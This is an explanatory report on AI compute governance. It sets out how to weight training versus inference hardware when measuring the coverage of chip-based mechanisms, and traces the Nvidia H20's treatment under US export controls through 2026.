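# Measuring how much AI compute is governed: training compute and inference compute as separate denominators

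## What a coverage share measures, and why training and inference need different hardware

Compute governance is an approach to regulating artificial intelligence through the chips that train and run AI models. Chips are easier to regulate than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy, because advanced chips are physical objects that come from a few factories, cost a great deal and draw a lot of power. Most proposals attach a technical or legal mechanism to the chips, such as a feature that verifies a chip's location. No mechanism would reach every chip, so evaluating a proposal involves estimating what fraction of the world's AI compute it would reach. This fraction, called the coverage share, is governed compute divided by all AI compute, where a chip counts as governed only if the mechanism actually reaches it.

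The difficulty lies in the denominator. The world's AI chips come in many types of very different power, so adding them up takes a weight for each type:

**Coverage share = Σ (gᵢ × wᵢ) ÷ Σ (nᵢ × wᵢ)**

Here *i* runs over the types of chip, *gᵢ* is the number of governed chips of type *i*, *nᵢ* is the total number of chips of that type, and *wᵢ* is the weight of each chip of that type. Whoever computes the share has to decide which types to include and how much weight to give each one.

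### Admission and weight

The choice of which chips to count in the denominator matters because AI chips are a tiny part of the chip industry. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. If every chip counted, a mechanism in all of these AI chips would give a coverage share near zero, even though it covered nearly all the hardware that matters. Chips such as washing-machine controllers clearly don't belong in the denominator. Harder cases include data-centre chips several generations old and gaming cards, which some customers have bought in bulk and wired together for AI training. A reasonable test is whether a chip is frontier-relevant, meaning that it would add materially to training or running the most capable models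 at a realistic cost. Which chips pass still depends on how "materially" and "realistic" are defined.

The choice of weight matters because a chip has several kinds of performance. Training-relevant compute is the count of chips weighted by their usefulness for large training runs, usually measured by arithmetic speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). Inference-relevant compute is the count weighted by usefulness for running finished models. That could be measured by memory bandwidth (how many bytes per second move between the chip's memory and its arithmetic units), memory capacity (how many bytes the chip can hold), or serving capacity (the output a chip delivers on a stated workload).

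The same governance mechanism, applied to the same chips, can have very different coverage shares depending on what is measured. Suppose the world holds 1,000 governed chips, each with 1,000 trillion FLOP/s and 3 terabytes per second (TB/s) of memory bandwidth, and 1,000 ungoverned chips, each with 200 trillion FLOP/s and 4 TB/s. Coverage is 50% by number of chips, 83% by arithmetic speed (1,000 out of 1,200), and 43% by memory bandwidth (3 out of 7).

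Coverage by bandwidth equals coverage by arithmetic, multiplied by the ratio of bandwidth to arithmetic among the governed chips and divided by the same ratio for the whole stock. If every chip had the same ratio, the two coverage shares would be equal, and for many leading chips they nearly are. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, lists 989.5 trillion FLOP/s and 3.35 TB/s for Nvidia's H100, and 2,250 trillion FLOP/s and 8.0 TB/s for its successor, the B200. If a stock held equal numbers of both and only the B200s were governed, coverage would be 69.5% by arithmetic and 70.5% by bandwidth. The choice of measure matters more when governed and ungoverned chips have different ratios, as with the H20, which Nvidia built with slow arithmetic and fast memory.

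### The mechanisms, and the chips they may miss

O'Gara and colleagues describe four kinds of mechanism. Location verification would have a chip report its location, so that its owner can show that nobody has diverted it to a forbidden buyer. Offline licensing would let a chip work only while it holds a valid cryptographic licence. Verifiable reporting would produce trustworthy evidence about a training run or a deployment, such as how much compute it used, without exposing the model. Verification of cluster configuration would establish which chips a developer has connected, perhaps through encrypted links, and could cap their number.

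*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts twenty mechanisms by function (monitoring, verification, enforcement) and by readiness. They range from the billing records that cloud companies already keep to tamper-resistant on-chip counters that would meter every operation. No working prototype of these counters exists. Billing records cover rented chips of any age but miss chips in a company's own building. An on-chip counter would work in either place, but only in chips that contain it.

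Older chips are therefore one group that a mechanism can miss. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for developing on-chip mechanisms, then a further 4 years before enough chips carry them. How much the older chips matter again depends on whether chips are weighted by arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth. If every new chip carries the mechanism from some date, no chip retires, and the world's total arithmetic speed doubles each year, then after four years the older chips hold a sixteenth of that speed, or about 6%. If total memory bandwidth grows by only 60% a year, they still hold about 15% of the bandwidth.

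The growth rates in this example are invented, but some evidence supports the gap between them. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while bandwidth rose 17-fold. However, AI models use numbers shorter than 64 bits, and the step from H100 to B200 raised bandwidth slightly more than 16-bit arithmetic speed, so arithmetic speed does not always grow faster. Where it does, old chips make up a larger share of an inference count than of a training count.

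Chinese-made chips form another pool. O'Gara and colleagues point out that chip design, fabrication and chipmaking equipment are concentrated in a few companies, mostly in countries allied with the United States, and a government can press those companies to build a mechanism into chips. It has no such leverage over chips that Chinese companies design and make. Ansari thinks the period in which this concentration makes hardware governance workable is shrinking, and is about as long as the mechanisms will take to develop.

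O'Gara and colleagues cite evidence of large-scale chip smuggling to countries under export controls. Smuggled chips belong in the denominator. They also count as governed if they have a working location check that the new owner hasn't defeated, since the chip's location reports, or their absence, would reveal the diversion.

### Three kinds of work: pretraining, prefill and decode

A language model uses a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, to predict what comes next in a text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

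Pretraining sets the model's weights. The developer feeds in a batch of existing text, and the chips compute the model's prediction for the next token at every position. They compare these predictions with the real text, work backwards through the model to find how each weight contributed to the error, and adjust all the weights slightly. This process repeats with new batches for weeks or months. Since the text already exists, the chips can process every position at the same time, so they can read a weight from memory once and use it for thousands of tokens.

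Inference, or running a finished model, has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the user's whole input in one parallel pass. For each token, it computes intermediate results called keys and values and stores them in the KV cache for use in processing later tokens. In decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the one before, so for every token the chip has to run the model again, read the entire KV cache and add one entry to it.

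Ma and Patterson note that arithmetic often limits prefill, which resembles training, whereas memory limits decode. Operators therefore often run the two on different servers.

| | Pretraining | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed | Usually the limit | Often the limit | Mostly idle when there are few users |
| Memory bandwidth | Secondary | Secondary | Usually the limit |
| Memory capacity | Weights, gradients and training state, spread over many chips | Weights and the new cache | Weights, plus a cache for every user |
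| Links between chips | High bandwidth, to pool gradients | Enough to pass the cache on, if decode runs elsewhere | Low delay, for frequent small messages |

### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline

Engineers explain the difference with a ratio. The arithmetic intensity of a task is the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of a 2025 textbook by Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, sets out the reasoning. A task needs a certain time for its arithmetic (operations divided by the chip's FLOP/s) and a certain time for moving data (bytes divided by bandwidth). A chip can usually do both at once, so the slower of the two sets the pace:

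**Time ≈ the larger of (operations ÷ arithmetic speed) and (bytes ÷ bandwidth)**

The roofline model is named for the shape of its graph, which plots attainable speed against intensity. Speed rises in a straight line while bandwidth is the limit, then stays flat once the chip reaches its top arithmetic speed. The corner, often called the ridge point, is where intensity equals top arithmetic speed divided by bandwidth.

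NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but notes that this figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut available only when half the numbers are zeros in a fixed pattern. The rate for ordinary dense arithmetic is half that, about 989 trillion. Memory bandwidth is 3.35 TB/s, so the ridge point is 989 ÷ 3.35, or roughly 295 operations per byte. Any task that performs fewer operations per byte leaves some of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused.

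Matrix multiplication takes up most of a language model's running time. With 16-bit values, its intensity is about equal to the number of tokens processed together, as long as that number is small compared with the dimensions of the matrices. Pretraining easily exceeds the required intensity. How To Scale Your Model gives the example of 512 text sequences of 4,096 tokens each, spread over 128 chips, which comes to about 16,000 tokens per chip, more than fifty times what an H100 needs.

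### Decoding for one user

Decode for a single user is the other extreme. Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, takes up 16 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter. To generate one token, a single H100 must read all 16 GB from memory, which takes 4.8 milliseconds. It must also do one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 16 billion operations, which take 0.016 milliseconds. The arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time.

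That is two operations for every two bytes, or an intensity of 1 operation per byte, compared with the H100's ridge point of 295. Storing the weights in 8 bits raises the intensity to 2. A chip with the same memory as the H100 but a tenth of its arithmetic speed would generate this answer just as fast, at about 200 tokens per second at best.

During prefill of a 2,000-token input, the same chip still reads the 16 GB of weights once, in 4.8 milliseconds, but has about 32 milliseconds of arithmetic to do. The slower chip would take ten times as long. So a rule that restricts only arithmetic speed slows pretraining and the reading of long inputs, but has little effect on how fast the chip writes answers for one user.

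### What batching changes

No large provider serves one user at a time. Servers decode for many users in a batch, and each weight, once it has come out of memory, serves all of them. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compares this to one trip to a warehouse that fills many orders. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, puts it in a formula. For a model with *N* parameters of *p* bytes each, a batch of *b* users, arithmetic speed *C* and bandwidth *B*, and ignoring the KV cache for the moment:

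**Time per token = the larger of (p × N ÷ B) and (2 × N × b ÷ C)**

The reading time on the left does not depend on *b*. Until the arithmetic time on the right reaches it, each extra user adds almost nothing to the total cost, and the cost per token falls in inverse proportion to the batch size. The two times are equal at *b* = *p* × *C* ÷ (2 × *B*), which for 16-bit weights on an H100 is again about 295. Beyond that point, adding users makes each one wait longer without lowering the cost per token.

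If providers could always run batches of 295, arithmetic speed would matter for decode about as much as it does for training, and one denominator might do for both. The KV cache gets in the way, because users can't share it (except where their inputs begin with the same text). Its size is:

**Cache per user = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per number**

The 2 stands for keys and values, and the heads are parallel units within each layer that look up earlier tokens. For Llama 3 70B, with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128, Singh calculates 327,680 bytes per token at 16 bits. One user with 128,000 tokens of context, such as a long report or a sizable software project, needs 42 GB, more than half of an H100's 80 GB. The model's weights take another 140 GB, so they do not fit on one H100 by themselves.

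Memory capacity is the first limit the cache reaches. The smaller Llama 3 8B leaves 64 GB free on an H100, which Singh calculates can hold about 488,000 tokens of cache. Split among 295 users, that is about 1,650 tokens each, or a few pages. If each user has 8,000 tokens of context, only 61 users fit. A chip with 192 GB, such as the B200 or AMD's MI300X, would fit 167.

Bandwidth is the next constraint, because the chip has to reread every user's cache for every token. With 61 users at 8,000 tokens each, each step reads the full 80 GB, which takes about 24 milliseconds. By the same accounting, the intensity is around 15 operations per byte, a twentieth of the ridge point, so memory is still the limit. The chip now produces up to 2,500 tokens per second in total, roughly thirteen times its output for a single user with the same context, but each user's speed has dropped from nearly 200 tokens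 per second to about 42.

Batching helps even less with longer contexts. For Llama 3 70B at 128,000 tokens, Singh's formulas give 2.6 operations per byte for one user and at most 11.3 at any batch size. He concludes that decode is memory-bound "everywhere that matters". His figures come from specifications rather than measurements, but his accounting of operations and bytes is hard to dispute for the models he covers.

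The conclusion is too strong for some other models. Developers can shrink the cache by storing it in fewer bits or by discarding entries the model seems unlikely to need, with some loss of quality. They can also redesign the model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, uses multi-head latent attention, which stores a compressed summary in place of the full keys and values. Singh calculates that DeepSeek-V2 needs about 69,000 bytes of cache per token, roughly a fifth of the figure for Llama 3 70B. This method requires more arithmetic, and Erdil finds that models of this type tend to hit the arithmetic limit in long contexts. The right weight for an inference denominator therefore depends partly on which models are in use.

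Most current trends seem to increase the need for memory. Ma and Patterson describe several that strain memory capacity and bandwidth: models with many specialised sub-networks, only a few of which process each token; models that write out long reasoning before they answer; longer contexts; and images and video. Of the trends they examine, only diffusion, which generates a whole output at once and then refines it, mainly needs more arithmetic.

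### Links between chips

The largest models need many chips for both training and inference, but the traffic between the chips differs. In pretraining, developers usually run many copies of the model on different data, and after each step the copies must pool their gradients, the computed adjustments to the weights. This pooling takes a great deal of bandwidth, which is why O'Gara and colleagues regard fast links as a key requirement for training and a promising place to put a control. Inference has no gradients to pool. Erdil notes that once the system has sent each request to one copy of the model, the copies don't need to communicate, so an operator can put them in different buildings without losing anything.

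Links between chips still matter within a single copy of a model. If the model is too large for one chip, it has to be split across several, which must exchange partial results many times for every token. These messages are small, so the delay in sending each one matters more than the link's bandwidth. The review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies memory, along with software, as the binding constraint of the coming years. But Erdil finds, in his model of serving at scale on Nvidia hardware, that the delay between chips limits speed more than memory bandwidth does. In a simplified version of his model with short contexts, Llama 3 70B reaches its top speed of about 234 tokens per second per user on about 26 H100s, and adding more chips makes it slower.

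The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Erdil asks how fast a provider can generate tokens by spreading one model over many chips, which also multiplies the available bandwidth. A provider that wants the cheapest tokens rather than the fastest will care more about memory. This is one more reason to doubt that a coverage share based on any single chip specification can reflect usefulness for inference.

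*Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference* (2026) compared roofline predictions with real running times on H100s and found that the predictions were off by 57% on average for prefill and 40% for decode. On the newer GB300, the errors were 58% and 56%. At small batch sizes, fixed overheads such as launching many small routines take up much of each decode step, and the roofline leaves them out because it counts only operations and bytes. The roofline explains well enough why a chip suits one kind of work better than another, but it is a poor source of exact weights, which is the argument for measuring serving capacity directly.

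### The score in US export rules

The weight with legal force in the United States is built on arithmetic alone. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that runs US export controls, rewrote its control-list entry for advanced chips, numbered 3A090, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The central score is total processing performance, or TPP:

**TPP = peak dense operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the numbers**

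For the H100 at 16 bits, this is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. At 8 bits the chip performs twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so the score is the same. Multiplying by bit length is meant to stop a chip from scoring higher merely because it works with shorter numbers.

The regulations, in a copy that CustomsMobile last checked in August 2026, also require licence applicants to state the aggregate TPP of each export item, calculated by adding up the TPP of the individual chips. This is the weighted sum from the coverage formula, with TPP as the weight. A shipment of 1,000 H100s has an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 million.

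TPP does not account for memory. AMD's MI300X performs up to 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 20,912, or 1.3 times that of an H100. Analysts who measure the world's stock of AI compute in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak arithmetic speed, would also count it as 1.3. But the MI300X has 1.6 times the H100's memory bandwidth and 2.4 times its memory capacity.

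### An open research question

Most data-centre chips can train models one week and serve users the next, and an outsider has trouble telling which they are doing. This makes it hard to avoid the choice of weight by sorting chips according to use. Ansari reports that software classifiers have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power draw and network traffic, but that was with cooperative cloud providers. Nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against an operator who disguises the work. For now, a denominator has to be based on what chips could do.

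In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) list as an open question which hardware properties best indicate that a chip is suitable for training, inference or both. Their candidates are arithmetic throughput, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the bandwidth of links between chips. They call for metrics that identify the hardware of concern while excluding the vast majority of the world's computing. They also ask how much efficiency a developer loses, and how much more it pays, by using many weak chips instead of fewer strong ones with the same total speed. A lot of older and slower hardware is relevant to frontier AI and belongs in the denominator if this penalty is small, but most of it can be left out if the penalty is large.

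## The Nvidia H20: slow at arithmetic, strong in memory

Nvidia designed the H20, a data-centre chip, for the Chinese market after US export rules barred the company from selling its better chips there. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but its memory is larger and faster. Each H20 therefore adds little to a count of training compute, but in most counts of inference compute it equals or slightly exceeds an H100.

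### The thresholds of 2022 and 2023

BIS first restricted AI chips in October 2022. Exporting a chip to China required a licence if the chip met two conditions. Its score, calculated much as TPP is now, had to be at least 4,800, equivalent to 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. It also had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. The rule did not count memory bandwidth, because the 600 GB/s threshold excluded traffic with volatile memory, which holds a model's weights while it runs.

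Because the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, Nvidia could keep the H100's arithmetic speed and slow the links between chips. In March 2023 it announced the H800, an H100 modified in this way. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, notes that the H800 was on sale for nearly seven months before the US government stopped the sales. DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in less than two months.

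The second rule, in October 2023, closed this route. As the law firm Baker McKenzie summarises it, BIS dropped the links between chips as a parameter and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The density test stops a manufacturer from selling one powerful design as several small chips that each score below the limit. For data-centre chips bound for China, the 2023 thresholds were:

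| TPP | Performance density | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence needed, refusal presumed |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence needed, refusal presumed |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS, which can object |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS, which can object |

BIS gave training as the reason for the new numbers. It wanted to cover chips that the first rule had missed but that were still useful for training advanced AI, and it intended the lower tier for chips that a buyer with enough money could use to train large systems. It also asked the public for designs that would let a group of, for example, 256 chips work together at full speed while limiting traffic outside the group to 1 GB/s. BIS suggested that it could exempt such products because they would allow training only at small or medium scale. Yet 256 fast chips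 are more than enough to serve most models to users. The preamble mentions China's deployment of AI as well as its development, but none of the thresholds measures what deployment needs.

### How the H20 fits under the lines

Within weeks Nvidia had samples of a chip that complied, the H20. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, an article by Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, described the company as "perfectly straddling the line" on both peak performance and density. The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, 32 points short of the lower tier. Because that is above 1,600, its density must also stay below 3.2, so the chip must be larger than 740 square millimetres. Nvidia met both limits by reducing the arithmetic speed of a large chip from its Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

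| | H100 | H20 | H20 relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second (dense) | 989.5 trillion | 148 trillion | 15% |
| TPP | 15,832 | 2,368 | 15% |
| Memory capacity | 80 GB | 96 GB | 120% |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s | 119% |
| Links to other chips | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 100% |
| Ridge point (operations per byte) | 295 | 37 | 13% |

The H800 had fast arithmetic and slow links, and the H20 reverses this. Its 900 GB/s links are well above the 2022 rule's limit, but its TPP of 2,368 is low enough that the rule would not have covered it either.

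Now suppose the world's stock consists of one million H100s, all governed, and one million H20s, none of them governed. From the specifications in the table, coverage comes to:

- **by number of chips:** 1 ÷ 2 = 50%
- **by arithmetic speed:** 989.5 ÷ (989.5 + 148) = 87%
- **by memory bandwidth:** 3.35 ÷ (3.35 + 4.0) = 46%
- **by memory capacity:** 80 ÷ (80 + 96) = 45%

An official who reported 87% coverage would be right about pretraining capacity, but more than half of the memory bandwidth would be outside the mechanism.

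In April 2025 IFP drew attention to orders worth $16 billion from three Chinese companies, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. At about $12,000 a chip, that is some 1.33 million H20s. IFP called this more than six times the size of Colossus, the data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI, which then held 200,000 chips. That comparison counts chips and does not measure arithmetic or memory bandwidth. If every chip in Colossus was an H100, the orders matched one Colossus in arithmetic and about eight in memory bandwidth.

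### How fast the H20 is in practice

Most arguments about the H20 cite the claim that it runs language models 20% faster than an H100. Patel and colleagues made this claim in November 2023, before mass production began, and IFP repeated it in 2025, citing their article. In *Ban the H20*, a March 2025 guest post for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Somala claims more specifically that at small batch sizes the H20 generates 20% more tokens per second at peak and has 25% less delay between tokens.

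The first figure is close to what the roofline model predicts from the H20's 19% advantage in memory bandwidth. The second is harder to explain, since 19% more bandwidth should cut the delay by only 16%. Fixed overheads are probably similar on two chips of the same family, which would narrow the H20's lead further. So the 20% is plausible as a best case for one phase of inference. IFP's shorter version, that the H20 is 20% faster "at inference", leaves out that this holds for only one phase.

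The claim fails most clearly in prefill. Reading a 2,000-token input with Llama 3 8B takes about 32 milliseconds of arithmetic on an H100 and 216 on an H20. The H20 then writes each token 0.8 milliseconds faster, so for a single user the H100 finishes first only if the reply is shorter than roughly 240 tokens. If the model writes 5,000 tokens, as a reasoning model easily might, the H20 needs about 20 seconds and the H100 about 24. An operator could also use other chips for prefill and H20s only for decode.

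The H20 can lose its lead when batches are large. With very short contexts, it reaches its arithmetic limit at 37 users. The H100 overtakes it at about 44 users and can produce up to 6.7 times as many tokens.

With longer contexts, the H20 keeps its lead even when its memory is full. At 8,000 tokens per user, it can serve 76 users of Llama 3 8B at once, compared with 61 on an H100. Both chips take about the same time to read their entire memory, so each user gets about the same speed and the H20 produces about a quarter more tokens in total. Arithmetic still doesn't limit the H20, because the work requires only about 16 operations per byte, less than half its ridge point.

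Somala reports that chips typically use about 10% of their peak arithmetic capacity when generating tokens, compared with 30–50% in training. Ten per cent of an H100's peak is 99 trillion operations per second. An H20 can do 148 trillion, so most of the capacity Nvidia removed would have gone unused when generating tokens.

Model design can undo this advantage. Somala points out that DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention shifts short and medium contexts from the memory limit towards the arithmetic limit. He thinks long contexts remain limited by memory, but Erdil found otherwise. The disagreement matters more for the H20 than for the H100, because the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at an eighth of the intensity (operations per byte read from memory). DeepSeek may therefore have made the H20 less attractive relative to the H100, while making models cheaper to serve on both chips.

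### Training on H20s

The H20's low arithmetic speed makes training expensive but still possible. Matching the arithmetic of one H100 takes 6.7 H20s, or about $80,000 worth at IFP's price. But the H20 has the fast links that a large training run needs, and a company that already owns tens of thousands of H20s wouldn't have to buy them for training.

IFP's main example is Hunyuan-Large, a language model from Tencent that took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Tencent's public code repository mentions H20s in connection with training the model, and IFP cites an independent analysis that supports the view that the model was trained on them. However, the instructions in the repository cover only fine-tuning, a much smaller round of further training on an existing model. They are good evidence that Tencent trained something on H20s, but weaker evidence that it did the pretraining on them.

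It could have done so. At 40% of peak speed, 10,000 H20s would complete that many operations in about ten weeks, and IFP estimated that China already had a million of the chips. The H20 therefore also belongs in a training denominator, with a low weight. Leaving it out would understate what a buyer with enough of them can do.

### The case for restricting inference hardware

Somala and IFP both argued in the spring of 2025 that export rules restricted the wrong quantity. When BIS chose its thresholds, pretraining was the main way to make models more capable. Since then, developers had found ways to improve capability through inference, using models that reason at length before answering, agents that work through long tasks, and models that generate training data for their successors. Somala added that automated AI research would need inference hardware to run the research agents. If that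 is right, a chip that is good only at inference still helps its owner reach the frontier.

Part of Somala's argument was that if controls waited until inference dominated, the stockpile would already be in place. Export controls take a year or two to take effect, because chips bought earlier stay in service. The delay is longer for inference, where an old chip remains useful as long as its memory is adequate. IFP also argued that because manufacturing capacity limits Nvidia's sales, each H20 uses capacity that could have produced a better chip for an American or allied buyer.

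IFP proposed two ways to write this into the rules. One was to restrict any data-centre AI chip packaged with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside the processor, if that memory would need a licence when sold separately. BIS already controlled such memory as a component, so this version could reuse existing definitions. The other was to make memory bandwidth a third parameter, alongside TPP and performance density. A numerical limit is easier to adjust as technology changes, and this one would also give the rules a measure suited to inference as well as one suited to training.

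IFP thought existing law already covered the pending orders. The H20 was below the AI thresholds but still subject to a rule against supplying chips for a supercomputer in China. US regulations define a supercomputer as a system that fits within 41,600 cubic feet and performs at least 200 petaflop/s (200,000 trillion operations per second) of 32-bit arithmetic or 100 petaflop/s of 64-bit arithmetic. IFP estimated that about 2,700 H20s would reach this limit, so the buyers would have needed to split their chips among nearly 500 separate clusters to stay legal. It also calculated that Tencent would have needed four to nine months to train Hunyuan-Large on fewer than 2,700 chips, and concluded that the company had probably used more.

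This reasoning has some gaps. The limit of 2,700 chips uses the H20's speed in TF32, a shortened format that Nvidia's chips use in place of full 32-bit numbers. At the chip's ordinary 32-bit speed of 44 trillion operations per second, the limit would be about 4,500 chips, and a legal cluster could have trained the model in two to five months. IFP also assumes that buyers want large connected clusters because these are more efficient. That is true for training, but a company that only serves users can run many small groups of chips with no links between the groups. The definition does not make clear whether such groups in the same room count as one supercomputer.

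### The licence requirement of April 2025

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia directly that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. Nvidia disclosed the terms in a filing with the securities regulator. The requirement also covered any other chip "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". It applied to exports to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, to other countries under US arms embargoes, and to companies with headquarters or a parent in any of those places.

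This wording does not mention arithmetic speed. It sets the threshold at the H20's own memory and link bandwidth. Neither the 2022 nor the 2023 rules restricted memory bandwidth, and the 2023 rules did not restrict link bandwidth either. Read literally, the wording would not cover the H100 on memory bandwidth, which is only 3.35 TB/s, but would cover it on link bandwidth. The H100 had already been barred long before because of its TPP. *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters report of 15 April by Nellis and Freifeld, adds that the Commerce Department had also restricted AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips.

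The stated reason was narrower than the case Somala and IFP had made. According to Nvidia's filing, the requirement addressed the risk that the chips might end up in a supercomputer in China. IFP added a note to its article saying that the government considered the exports a violation of the supercomputer rule, but the filing mentions only a risk. It is odd that the letter selected chips by how fast they move data, because the regulations define a supercomputer by arithmetic speed. BIS may have cited supercomputers simply because it had a legal power tied to them and none tied to inference.

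Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales for the quarter that ended on 27 April, and a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use. At $12,000 a chip, those sales would be about 380,000 more H20s.

### The reversal, and sales since

The restriction lasted about three months. In July the administration assured Nvidia that shipments could resume (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Fortune (2025) linked the change to a truce in the trade war with China, so the government was answering advocates of a ban with a trade bargain rather than a new view of what the chip could do. In August the administration announced that it would let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers in exchange for 15% of the proceeds. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, argued that licensed sales would benefit the US economy,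 but said the government had published no regulation to implement the 15% share.

Licences did not bring the sales back. A few Chinese customers had received them by late August, according to Fortune, but Nvidia recorded no H20 revenue from China that quarter. H20 sales in the next quarter were about $50 million. Nvidia attributed the lack of large orders to geopolitics and growing competition within China, according to VectorShift's summary of the company's November 2025 earnings call.

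In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire doubted that competition had much to do with Beijing's refusal to admit the H20. He argued that Chinese chipmakers could not produce nearly enough chips, so the refusal was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better ones. Events at first seemed to support his view. On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200, which has faster memory than the H100. Its TPP of 15,832, reported by Cao in the *South China Morning Post*, is more than six times the H20's. A January 2026 rule set the terms for licences.

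But Beijing also restricted imports of the H200, which it should have welcomed if it had only been bargaining. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, describes around 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese approval, while several large internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each. The report gives the motive as a wish to depend less on American technology, which explains both refusals better than bargaining does.

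Nvidia's leadership kept arguing for access to the Chinese market. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes Jensen Huang, then chief executive, as saying in April 2026 that conceding the market was "a disservice to our country". By August, Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-centre computing in China in its outlook for the following quarter, but it then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products there, a total that includes both the H20 and the H200. On 17 November 2026 Kress, by then interim chief executive, said that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent.

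None of this applies to the H20s that China bought before April 2025. Somala cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia made more than a million in 2024 alone, most of them probably for China. An export licence can govern only chips that have yet to ship. Location verification could in principle cover chips that have already shipped, since IFP describes a version that needs no extra hardware, but the owners would have to install it and have little reason to. A million H20s add the equivalent of about 150,000 H100s to the ungoverned stock if measured by arithmetic speed, or about 1.2 million if measured by memory bandwidth.

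## How US rules define the chips that count

Any rule that controls AI chips has to define which chips it covers, and that definition sets the denominator. If an official reports tracking 90% of controlled chips, the figure excludes any chips outside the definition. The H20 showed how much a definition based on arithmetic performance can leave out. Since then, US regulators and members of Congress have added memory bandwidth to several definitions, but the strictest tests still measure only arithmetic performance.

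### Caps on arithmetic, controls on memory

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion rule, which would have limited how much AI compute most countries could import. The rule set no limit for eighteen close allies and kept countries under US arms embargoes, including China, largely barred. It capped nearly every other country at 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, enough for about 49,900 H100s. Small buyers could each import another 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s), which didn't count toward the national cap.

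A cap in TPP limits how much arithmetic capacity a country can buy, but not how much memory comes with it. Nvidia's H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, but 4.8 TB/s of memory bandwidth instead of 3.35 TB/s. A country that used its whole cap on H200s would get 43% more bandwidth than one that bought H100s. AMD's MI325X has the same arithmetic speed as the MI300X, with 6.0 TB/s of bandwidth and 256 GB of memory. A country could import only 37,800 of them under the cap, but together they would still have 36% more bandwidth than the H100s and 2.4 times the memory capacity. H20s would not have counted toward the cap, because their scores were too low for the control-list entry.

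The rule also applied TPP limits to companies. An American cloud provider with the broadest authorisation had to keep at least half of its total TPP in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one capped country. The rule also restricted exports of model weights. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, this part applied at first to closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. That threshold also measures training, and it is a poor guide to how much hardware a buyer would need to run the model.

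The caps never took effect. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes a May 2025 announcement that BIS would not enforce certain of the rule's new requirements, though people usually call the rule rescinded. Under an older requirement, exporters still need a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips are going to a third country.

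In December 2024, a month before the Diffusion rule, BIS controlled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) separately for the first time. The control applies to memory stacks with a bandwidth density (bandwidth divided by package area) above 2 GB/s per square millimetre. A standard stack of HBM3, the type in the H100, moves 819 GB/s from a package of about 110 square millimetres, so its density is around 7.4. BIS judged that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit.

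The control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) does not depend on arithmetic performance, but it applies only to memory sold separately. Once a manufacturer has packaged the memory stacks with a processor, and processing is the package's main function, the arithmetic thresholds apply instead. A Chinese chipmaker therefore could not buy HBM3 stacks without a licence, while a Chinese internet company could buy the same kind of memory inside an H20. The control limits how many memory-rich chips Chinese companies can build, but not how many they can import.

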